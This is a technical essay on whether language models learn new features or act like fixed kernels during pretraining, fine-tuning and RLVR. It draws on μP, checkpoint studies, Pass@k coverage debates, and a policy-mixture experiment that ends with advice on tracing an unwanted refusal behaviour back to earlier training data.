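Geiger and colleagues tested small image classifiers by running kernel regression with the classifiers' final kernels. That test is infeasible for large language models because it needs a kernel value for every pair of training examples, and a billion predicted words would give 10¹⁸ pairs. The evidence about pretraining is therefore less direct, and comes from how well pretrained models handle later tasks, from how developers scale their models, and from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

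### What transfer requires

A pretrained network usually learns a new task from far fewer examples than a network that starts from random weights. The standard explanation is that pretraining supplied useful hidden features. An infinitely wide lazy network can't work this way, because its hidden features and its kernel are the same after pretraining as before. If it has learned a function f_A and then trains on a second task with answers y, it ends at

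f(x) = f_A(x) + Σⱼ βⱼ · K(x, xⱼ), where β = K⁻¹(y − f_A)

This is the earlier formula for kernel regression with f_A in place of the random starting function, so pretraining has changed only where the regression starts.

A better starting function can still help, but it has to resemble the new target. Suppose f_A and the target both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The mean squared gap left to fit is then 2 − 2ρ, compared with 1 for a network that starts at zero, so lazy pretraining narrows the gap only if ρ is above 1/2. If the new task reverses the old labels, the gap is 4. If the network had learned good features, flipping the signs of its output weights would be enough, and all the features could stay the same.

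Wentworth doubted this argument when a proponent made it in 2021. Besides the point about combinations of units, Wentworth noted that a better starting point can speed up training and change which of the many exact fits the network reaches, so a fixed kernel doesn't rule out transfer. Wentworth also thought lazy models captured nearly everything that makes networks good at their original task. If so, and if lazy models couldn't transfer, transfer would have to depend on something unrelated to performance on the original task, which seemed implausible.

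The proponent accepted that a lazy network can transfer a little, but called this the minimum possible. Learning one task that involves eyes would help with another only if the eyes related to the output in the same way in both. On the second point, the proponent replied that kernels had matched networks only on fairly simple tasks. Göring and colleagues later found that a kernel kept up with a convolutional network only up to about 10,000 images, which supports that reply. Wentworth wanted experiments rather than proofs, but a quick search turned up only one relevant study. Transfer seemed to work in that study, but the system was too small for Wentworth to conclude much.

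The proponent's argument is right about the infinite-width limit but is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. A language model's later tasks often have the same output as pretraining, a prediction of the next word. A user who wants a translation can write a prompt that a translation would naturally follow, so f_A may already be close to the new target. A lazy model that predicted text well enough could succeed at such tasks without any new hidden features.

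Transfer is better evidence when the later task uses the hidden features directly. St-Arnaud and colleagues recount that in the word-analogy experiment, where lazy features were useless, features from a μP network scored well above zero. But those networks had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Transfer is therefore a good reason to doubt that pretrained language models are at the lazy limit, but it doesn't measure how far from it they are.

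### What the use of μP reveals

μP, the set of scaling rules that keeps every layer learning as width grows, came out of the theory of feature learning. Developers use it mainly to save money. They train many small models, often more than a hundred, to find the best learning rate and similar settings, and then use those settings for one large model. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, report that several open language-model projects have adopted it. By 2026, Chickering, Wang and colleagues, in *GQA-μP*, could cite its use in models of up to at least 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

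There is only weak evidence about the best-known closed models. Blake and colleagues point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists the paper on tuning with μP among its references but never cites it in the text, and that the code for xAI's Grok contains multipliers of the kind μP uses. The reference could be left over from a draft or an abandoned experiment. Leading laboratories do not publish most of the details that would settle the matter, such as each layer's starting weights and learning rate.

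Even documented use of μP is limited evidence of a model's regime. Settings carry over between sizes when training behaves similarly at every width, which also happens under the scaling that leads to the NTK limit, so successful transfer doesn't show that a model learns features. The absence of μP doesn't show that a model is lazy either, since Karkada suggests that networks of moderate width may also learn features under the default rules. μP does offer some assurance that a wider model won't be lazier than the small ones.

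That assurance depends on applying the rules correctly. Blake and colleagues found that learning rates did not transfer across widths under standard μP in a typical Llama-style training set-up. The original demonstration had used a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data. Transfer worked again after they removed the trainable weights from the normalization layers, which rescale hidden outputs, and made weight decay independent of the learning rate.

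Chickering and colleagues found a similar failure in grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that Llama 3 and Qwen3 use. They derived corrected rules, the first for this design, as far as they know. Some layers of a model may therefore learn at the wrong rate even if its developers followed μP.

### CompleteP and the effect of depth

μP was designed for width, but large models are also deep. Each block of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. With L blocks, the rule is

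h_next = h + L^(−α) · F(h)

where h is the stream, F is what the block computes and α determines how much deep networks scale down each block. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two leading candidates, α = 1/2 and α = 1. They call the second CompleteP.

Their theoretical case for α = 1 concerns laziness within a block. Suppose a block has just two weights and computes F(h) = w₂·w₁·h. For the network to learn at the same overall speed at any depth, a training step has to change each weight by about L^(α−1). The block's output is scaled by L^(−α), so the part of its change that is linear in the weight changes is about L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. The part that comes from w₁ and w₂ changing together is about L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the second part to the first is L^(α−1), which is 1 at any depth if α = 1. If α = 1/2, the ratio is 1/√L, or 0.1 for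 100 blocks, so the blocks of a very deep network become nearly linear in their own weights.

This is a narrower kind of laziness than in wide networks. Under both rules, the L blocks together change the residual stream by about its own size, so hidden features move substantially. When α = 1/2, only the joint effect of changes within a single block fades.

To compare the rules in practice, Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, academic prose and code. They used 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest models gave these results:

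| Model | Scaling rule | Loss on new text | Computation saved relative to μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | μP | 2.302 | – |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | α = 1/2 | 2.326 | −19.6% |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | μP | 2.386 | – |
| 179 layers, width 832 | α = 1/2 | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | CompleteP | 2.330 | 34.4% |

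CompleteP thus saved 12% of the computation in the model with the best shape and 34% in the deepest one. The baseline was μP without any correction for depth, which isn't the rule that makes blocks nearly linear, so these figures don't measure how much extra computation lazy training needs. Dey and colleagues attribute the savings to tuning. They chose the learning rate on a two-layer model, and under μP the best learning rate changes as layers are added.

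The comparison relevant to laziness is between α = 1/2 and α = 1. The nearly linear rule, α = 1/2, did worse at both depths, which fits the theory. However, its best learning rate also shifted with depth, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of linearity from that of poor tuning. Chickering and colleagues later derived the same depth rule as CompleteP without any argument about laziness, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two limits is more important to study. CompleteP is good evidence that scaling rules affect how much compute pretraining takes, but only weak evidence that some rules take more because they are lazy.

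### What changes between checkpoints

A more direct approach is to compare a model with its own starting point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, 2026) did this for a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on web text with six optimizers (update rules such as Adam). With every optimizer, the weights and the hidden outputs had both moved too far from their initial values after 5,000 steps for the training to be lazy. Weight decay alone can't explain the movement of the weights, because the researchers measured it by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size.

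The six models' hidden outputs also diverged from one another, although the models had the same starting weights and the same data. If all six had been lazy, their hidden outputs would have stayed close to the shared starting point and therefore to each other. Yet the gap in loss between any two models was almost the same on every batch of text. After 10,000 steps, for example, the model trained with the optimizer Muon had a loss about 0.07 lower than the Adam model's on almost every batch. The gap stopped being constant when Zhang and colleagues trained one of the models on academic papers or code instead. Which text a model predicts well evidently depends much more on the data than on the optimizer, even though the optimizer affects the hidden features the model uses.

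Movement doesn't show what the features have become. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed individual features in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once, so a single dictionary entry can describe the same feature at different times. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries and covered the output of a middle layer.

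To find out which features mattered, they tested whether a model preferred the right verb form, such as "the keys are" over "the keys is". They estimated how much this preference would change if they set a feature to zero, then worked out each checkpoint's share of the total effect. Some of the results for Pythia were:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
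|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on features for particular pieces of words, and later on features for grammatical categories. The later features are stronger evidence that training builds features rather than selecting them. Even a random transformer responds differently to different words, so a detector for "-ists" might come largely from the initial weights. A feature that responds to nouns with different endings, like "reactions" and "performance", is much less likely to be there by chance.

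A share of 0.00 means that a feature had almost no effect on verb agreement at that checkpoint, but the feature may still have existed. The comparison begins after a billion tokens of training, so it shows features emerging during pretraining but doesn't establish that the random network lacked them. A few features had odd histories. One that responds to "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Other features probably did the same job for a while, since it seems unlikely that the model lost this one and then built it again.

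Most of the change in behaviour came early. Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance level, to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, within the first 1.4% of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its hidden outputs kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Accuracy on a simple test is therefore a poor guide to when features stop changing.

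### Learning in stages

Models learn on a similar schedule from one pretraining run to the next. *PolyPythias* (2025) examines fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models, covering several sizes and random seeds. In nearly all of them, the models picked up basic linguistic information between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and made most of their improvement between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A few outlying runs were unstable. The order of learning therefore hardly depends on the seed, but this is little evidence about the regime, because two wide lazy networks with different seeds also learn in nearly the same way.

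Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a small proportion of solved comparisons. At first the models tended to choose whichever country appeared more often in the training text. Next they favoured either the first or the last country named in the question, and finally they chose the larger country.

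These stages depended on the training data. The preference for frequent names peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000, regardless of how many solved comparisons the data contained. It was much weaker when the text mentioned all countries about equally often. The correct method appeared at around step 2,500 when solved comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, and within 1,000 steps when they made up 1%. It never appeared at 0.01%. Chan and colleagues found the stages in the same order in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text alone, though not every stage appeared in every model and task.

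A lazy network can also adopt a shortcut and then drop it, so such stages don't establish that the models were learning features. Suppose one pattern, learned at rate 3, favours frequent names, and another, learned at rate 1, cancels this preference. The net preference is e^(−t) − e^(−3t), which rises from zero to 0.38 at about t = 0.55 and then falls back towards zero. Chan and colleagues inferred the stages from the models' answers, so their results are good evidence that data shape the course of learning but don't show what happened to the features.

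Abrupt changes are harder to explain by lazy training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) lists the formation of induction heads among the sudden transitions of training. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. It normally relies on a component in an earlier layer that records which word came before each position. Neither part works alone, so the gradient towards each is weak until the other has begun to form. The same kind of mutual dependence produced the sudden rises in deep linear networks, whereas a lazy network learns each pattern smoothly. A sudden rise in a score isn't conclusive, however, because accuracy can jump when gradually changing outputs cross a threshold.

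### Differences between layers and phases

A whole model may not fit into one regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* cites several studies in which the amount of feature learning varies continuously with the absolute and relative sizes of the layers' starting weights. In large models, the default scaling rules can also make some layers learn much faster than others. Blake and colleagues found an imbalance even under μP, where the learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, did not scale properly with width.

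Changes in hidden outputs can conceal such differences. If a layer computes h = Wx, a training step changes its output by approximately

Δh = ΔW·x + W·Δx

The first term comes from the layer's own weights and the second from changes in earlier layers. If the first is 1% of the output's size and the second is 100%, the output changes about as much as it can, but the layer's own weights contribute almost nothing. Chickering and colleagues found that this happens in grouped-query attention under the original μP rules, so they propose defining feature learning by the size of each layer's weight updates instead of the change in its outputs. Zhang and colleagues averaged hidden outputs over all layers, so their result shows that features changed somewhere in the model, but not that every layer was learning.

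The regime can also change during training. Pretraining seems more likely to begin with feature learning and become lazier later, as Fort and colleagues found in an image classifier, than to follow the reverse order, which Kumar and colleagues proposed for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) adds to the evidence against the lazy-first order in small models, where the hidden representation was already improving before the network began to generalise. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero near the end of pretraining, which should limit how far features move then. But OLMo's hidden outputs kept changing long after its accuracy levelled off. To tell whether late pretraining is close to lazy, researchers would have to linearize a model at a late checkpoint and train the linearized version alongside the original.

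Most of these studies measure hidden features, but Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined the tangent features of Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model from Google. The leading eigenvectors of its tangent kernel matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in its hidden outputs did. This suggests that the kernel of a pretrained model reflects the structure of language, but some of that structure may have been there before pretraining. In a small network that Lin trained on modular addition, one group of kernel eigenvectors matched the network's features from the start, while another came to match them only during training.

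### From open models to frontier models

Open models provide good evidence that pretraining changes hidden features substantially. The most detailed evidence about individual features comes from models with about a billion parameters, and the evidence about stages of behaviour extends to models with 32 billion. Outside researchers can only infer the regime of the largest commercial models from these results, because they don't have those models' early checkpoints or scaling rules.

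The inference is fairly safe with respect to width. Under the laziest of the stable scaling schemes, the relative change in a layer's output falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width. A model ten times as wide as an open one, with roughly 100 times as many parameters at the same depth, would then change its hidden outputs by about a third as much. This would reduce feature learning but leave it well above zero, and larger models usually train for longer, which gives their features more time to change. Developers also choose settings to lower the loss, so they would have a reason to avoid lazy training wherever it made their models worse.

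Inferences about how the learning is distributed across layers and over pretraining are less safe. Frontier models may have layers that barely learn, or long stretches late in pretraining when features hardly change, and the published studies of smaller models can't rule this out. They also don't show how many of a frontier model's features were absent from its random initial weights. The arithmetic for random directions makes it very unlikely that those weights would contain a detector for something as specific as a grammatical category by chance, but this argument is based on the size of the space of possible features, not on observations of a frontier model.

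## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Pretraining gives a language model features that its random starting weights almost certainly did not contain. If post-training is lazy, it may select from the features that pretraining built, so the same model can build features at one stage of training and select them at another.

### Laziness from a pretrained start

Researchers linearize a pretrained model in the same way as a randomly initialized one, but compute the tangent features at the pretrained weights. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) call lazy fine-tuning "kernel behaviour". They prove that it occurs in the infinite-width limit if the pretrained model already solves the new task in that limit. This may be because the starting output is then close to the target, which makes the number κ from the theory of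 lazy training small.

The wording of a task can make it more like what the model learned in pretraining. Malladi and colleagues, for example, follow a film review with "It was" and a blank, and fine-tuning adjusts the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" filling the blank. The alternative is to add a new output layer, which has had no pretraining.

Pretraining also makes some features easier to use than others. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* derives this effect for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own hidden unit. Among the exact fits to the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on each feature depends on how much pretraining used it. Suppose that all weights start at about 0.07, pretraining gives one feature a coefficient of 1 and another a coefficient of 0, and the researchers then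 reset the output weights to zero. By the paper's formula, the penalty for a coefficient of 0.1 in fine-tuning is about 30 times as large on the unused feature as on the used one.

In these networks, relying more on pretrained features generally makes fine-tuning lazier. The paper finds an exception when the first layer starts small relative to the output layer, which lets the network reuse its pretrained features and also refine them. Depending on the starting weights, fine-tuning can therefore be lazy or rich, and either kind may or may not depend on pretraining.

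### RLVR models and their linearizations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured how lazy post-training is in six publicly released models. For each model, they subtracted the weights of the model it started from. They put this difference into the linearization to predict the score of every possible next token, and converted the scores to probabilities. They then compared the predicted and actual probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

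At a divergence of 0.05, the linearization assigns about 5% less probability than the real model does to the tokens the real model would choose, taking a geometric average. At 12.7, it assigns them about 300,000 times less.

Four of the models were trained with RLVR, three using GRPO and one using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

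| Model | Parameters | Training | Divergence from linearization | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | RLVR, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder | 1.5 billion | RLVR, programming | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Polaris | 4 billion | RLVR, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| GT-Qwen3 | 8 billion | RLVR, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Supervised, mixed | 12.73 | 2.8% |
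| Klear-Reasoner | 8 billion | Supervised, mathematics and programming | 17.946 | 69.5% |

DeepScaleR and DeepCoder started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, the supervised model in the fifth row. Supervised fine-tuning had moved that model far outside the range where the linearization of its base model was accurate, and RLVR then stayed within the linear range around the supervised model. If RLVR selected anything in these two models, it selected from features that supervised fine-tuning had helped to build.

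A low divergence is weaker evidence of laziness than it looks. The divergence would be zero if RLVR had not changed the model, so it should be compared with how much the model's outputs changed. An average over tokens can also be low even if the linearization fails at the few tokens where the two models differ most. And because Nguyen and colleagues used the weights that real training had reached, the test doesn't show that training the linearization would have reached the same weights.

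They also compared the main directions of variation in each layer's outputs before and after training, and found that these rotated only slightly under RLVR but much more under supervised fine-tuning. They calculated part of the tangent kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples, and found that RLVR left most entries nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed many of them a great deal. Because RLVR improved accuracy despite these small changes, it fits the definition of lazy training fairly well.

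The share of unchanged weights is less informative. Klear-Reasoner had a larger share of unchanged weights than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet its linearization was by far the worst. Released models often store weights to only two or three significant digits, so rounding may also hide some small changes.

### Supervised fine-tuning that looks linear

Earlier studies had found supervised fine-tuning to be close to linear. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples of each label. On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression with the pretrained model's kernel consistently achieved at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Eight of those 12 also consistently showed kernel behaviour. Without a suitable prompt, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points short of fine-tuning on tasks where it came within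 3 points with one.

However, their thresholds for kernel behaviour were loose. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries counted as fixed if they changed by less than twice their original size on average. Some of these runs might not count as lazy by Nguyen and colleagues' measures.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, also used RoBERTa-base, and trained it with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. They added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, and proved a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can then differ from its linearization. Without the penalty, the KL divergence between the two was 0.21 on a test of grammatical acceptability and 0.54 on film reviews. A divergence of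 0.54 is large for a task with only two possible answers. If the fine-tuned model were certain of its answer, the linearization would give that answer a probability of only 58%. The strongest penalty reduced the divergences to 0.11 and 0.32, but also lowered accuracy by about five points on the first task and two on the second. The study is better evidence that developers can make fine-tuning more linear than that fine-tuning is linear without the penalty.

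So the studies disagree less than their titles suggest, but a large gap remains between fine-tuning on a few dozen examples and the two supervised models in the table. The amount of training probably explains part of it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Ring-Zero* that DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on 800,000 examples, while Malladi and colleagues' main experiments used at most 128 on a task with two labels. The length of training also matters in RLVR, where the linearization began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

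The source of the data may matter as much. RLVR trains a model on its own recent answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. A distilled model is trained to imitate a stronger model's text, much of which may have been improbable under its own starting weights. Its outputs therefore have to change more, which makes κ larger.

The learning rate is a third possible explanation. Malladi and colleagues found one task, sorting news by topic, that the pretrained kernel could solve even though fine-tuning on it with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. They suggest that the learning rate that worked best was too large to keep training linear. Nguyen and colleagues used a very small rate, one millionth, in their RLVR runs.

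These comparisons vary several things at once, so they can't show that reinforcement learning itself causes laziness. A better test would be to train a model by supervised learning on its own correct answers, with the same learning rate and number of steps as an RLVR run.

### Pass@k

Researchers separately dispute whether RLVR gives models new abilities. Most of the evidence comes from a measure called Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds independently with probability p, the probability for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

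Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RLVR, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts k | Pass@k before RLVR | Pass@k after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RLVR has made the model far more useful to someone who samples only one answer, but it has removed a solution the base model could reach. Pass@k with a large k is often called coverage because it approximates the share of problems a model can solve at all.

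Researchers usually estimate Pass@k from a larger number K of attempts, M of which are correct. The standard estimate, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is one minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one:

1 − C(K − M, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three. Of these, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of Pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

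### Whether RLVR adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the table's pattern in real models. It compares base and RLVR models from several families on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

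With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the problems it solved least often. In a set of school-level word problems, it reasoned validly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest ones it solved. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, because an answer has to pass a series of tests. They also found that base models gave reasonably high probability to the solutions that RLVR models wrote. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

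Factual recall gives a similar result. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes models that became much better at retrieving facts after reinforcement learning. Their advantage was large for k up to 64 and narrowed as k approached 256. A model can hardly learn a fact from rewards for correct answers if that fact never appears among its guesses, so selection is a natural explanation.

Other studies report gains in coverage. Nguyen and colleagues cite ProRL, in which longer reinforcement learning increased coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks, and work by Sun and colleagues, in which models learned new strategies on extremely hard tasks after a delay like that of grokking. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems. Ordinary RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but made others unsolvable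 that the base model had solved, so total coverage can fall even when a model solves new problems. Restricting updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed raised Pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the balance depends on how well the base model already does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, first removing those that it still couldn't solve after an initial RLVR run. They sorted the rest by difficulty and trained separate copies for 512 steps. The Pass@128 results on three benchmarks were:

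| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |

Training only on hard problems preserved coverage much better than the other two methods, but these figures are weak evidence that it expanded coverage. The gain on MATH-500 was about one problem out of 500, and coverage on Minerva fell slightly. With a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training only on hard problems lowered coverage from the base model's level on two of the three benchmarks, from 61.01 to 57.8 and from 91.30 to 89.1, and raised it by 0.24 points on Minerva. The results come from single runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

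The results are more favourable for problems that the base model had never solved. Pass@128 on these problems kept rising as hard-only training continued to 2,048 steps, although total coverage fell because the model forgot how to solve easier ones. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and would then probably succeed at least once in the next 128. Repeated sampling alone would therefore produce some apparent gains, but it wouldn't explain why they grew with training.

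A smaller experiment supports the idea that earlier learning interferes with later learning. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained networks on handwritten digits, with the most common digit about 16 times as frequent as the rarest, and then rewarded them for correct classifications. Coverage shrank in the pretrained networks but not in networks that started from random weights. When pretraining was more uneven, the starting kernel matched the labels of the rare digits less well, and the networks took longer to learn those digits.

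### Results at a trillion parameters

Tang and colleagues applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, far larger than the models Yue and Nguyen studied. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while Pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, and say that the discovery phase unlocks abilities that were dormant after pretraining.

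"Dormant" abilities might be rare variants rather than new ones. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, its Pass@1024 on that problem is about 10%. If training raises the frequency to one in 100, Pass@1024 rises to almost 100%, even though the model could already find the solution. Some of the early rise might also come from learning to present answers properly. Yue and colleagues note that base models often format answers badly, and Tang and colleagues credited only answers that followed a strict format and stopped at the right point.

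Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a 1.04-trillion-parameter model further on code, then applied reinforcement learning (RL) on programming tasks. Both the average score and the best score among K attempts improved during RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL did more than reweight a fixed pool of reasoning paths, but reweighting can also improve both scores when K is modest. In the example with problems A and B, Pass@8 rose from 36% to 50% even though the model gained no new solutions.

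These two reports show that the loss of coverage in smaller models isn't inevitable. They don't establish how much of the gain comes from rare solutions becoming common, and neither includes a measurement of how close the trained model was to its linearization.

### New abilities from nearly unchanged features

Even if RLVR hardly changes a model's weights or features, it could still have taught the model something new. A very wide lazy network, for example, can learn to classify digits from a random start while every weight and hidden unit stays almost where it was. Laziness therefore doesn't settle this dispute.

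Small changes in a language model can also compound over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it will succeed on 37% of attempts. Pass@1024 would rise from about 3% to nearly 100%, and most users would say that the model had learned to solve the problem, even though its accuracy at each step had improved only modestly.

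Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input, so old features can produce new sequences of reasoning. A slightly higher chance of writing "check this result" can lead to a long stretch of text that the base model would rarely have produced, even if the features that process each token are the same. The linearization in Nguyen and colleagues' study predicts the next token given the text so far, so its accuracy doesn't mean that the probability of an entire answer changes linearly with the weights.

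A large change in features also does not show that a network has learned something general, since networks that memorise random labels change their features a great deal without learning anything that applies to new examples.

Whether a solution existed before RLVR depends partly on how rare a solution can be and still count as existing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce any correct answer. In that sense every solution exists from the start, just as a random network "contains" every circuit that some mask would reveal. A more useful standard is whether the model produces the solution often enough for training to reward it. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem at a time. A solution that appears once in 100 attempts would turn up in about 15% of these groups, while one that appears once in a billion would almost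 certainly never be rewarded.

### Selection among policies

Outputs compete more clearly than features do, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a model that behaves like a mixture of several policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts. If wᵢ is the probability that the model follows policy i, rᵢ that policy's average reward and r̄ the average for the whole mixture, each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ through

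wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the scores at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Without the factor wᵢ in this equation, the weights would obey the replicator equation exactly, with reward as fitness. The extra factor gives common policies a further advantage. Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while a third has a weight of 0.4 and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.6, so the scores of the first two rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08. The ratio of the first weight to the second therefore grows, even though both policies earn the same reward, whereas under the replicator equation it would stay the same. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear from such a mixture.

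To test this on a real model, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labeled "Distribution: A" and refused if they were labeled "Distribution: B". Bob did the opposite. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

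The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model began to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On questions with label B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were otherwise identical. Rewarding correct answers on label B questions instead made the model answer mostly as Bob. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

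This is the clearest case of selection so far. Both policies existed before the reinforcement learning and seem not to have changed during it. The reward made Alice more frequent, which necessarily made Bob less frequent. But the researchers had built the two policies and named them so that they could count how often each appeared. An ordinary model may not have such distinct policies, and RLVR could change its ways of responding as well as how often it uses each one.

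In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) suggests why reinforcement learning also tends to favour common outputs in ordinary models. Part of a language model's tangent kernel comes from its last layer and depends on how similar the final hidden outputs are in two contexts. In two models with about three billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between unrelated examples was 0.61 and 0.66. When the similarity is positive, the effect of this part of the kernel is that rewarding a token in one context also raises its probability in the other, more than it raises any other token's. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, it becomes more confident and its answers become less varied. The rest of the kernel can produce more specific changes, so this doesn't always happen.

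Selection can still lead to something new if it continues long enough. Once training has made a rare first step common, the model will more often produce second steps that follow from it, and training can then reward those. Eyes evolved in much the same way, through many rounds of selection. An answer the base model would never have produced in practice could therefore emerge from a series of changes, each of which amplified something the model already did at that point. This would fit ProRL's results from longer training, although confirming that it happened there would require intermediate checkpoints.

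### Tracing an unwanted behaviour

The experiment with Alice and Bob shows how a developer can look for the origin of a behaviour in the wrong training data. Suppose the final model refuses every question labelled B, and the developer searches the reinforcement learning data for the cause. No question in that data has label B, and no reward favours refusal. The refusals come from the supervised examples, which linked them to Alice. Reinforcement learning made Alice common because her answers to other questions were correct.

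A developer should therefore test earlier versions of the model for the behaviour, with enough samples to find it even if it is rare. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 responses, a developer who draws 3,000 samples has about a 5% chance of missing the behaviour, compared with about 90% for 100 samples. If the behaviour appears before reinforcement learning, its form probably comes from the pretraining or supervised fine-tuning data, and it probably spread because of the rewards. Removing it from the earlier model may then work better than changing the rewards, because the new rewards might just favour another policy with the same fault.

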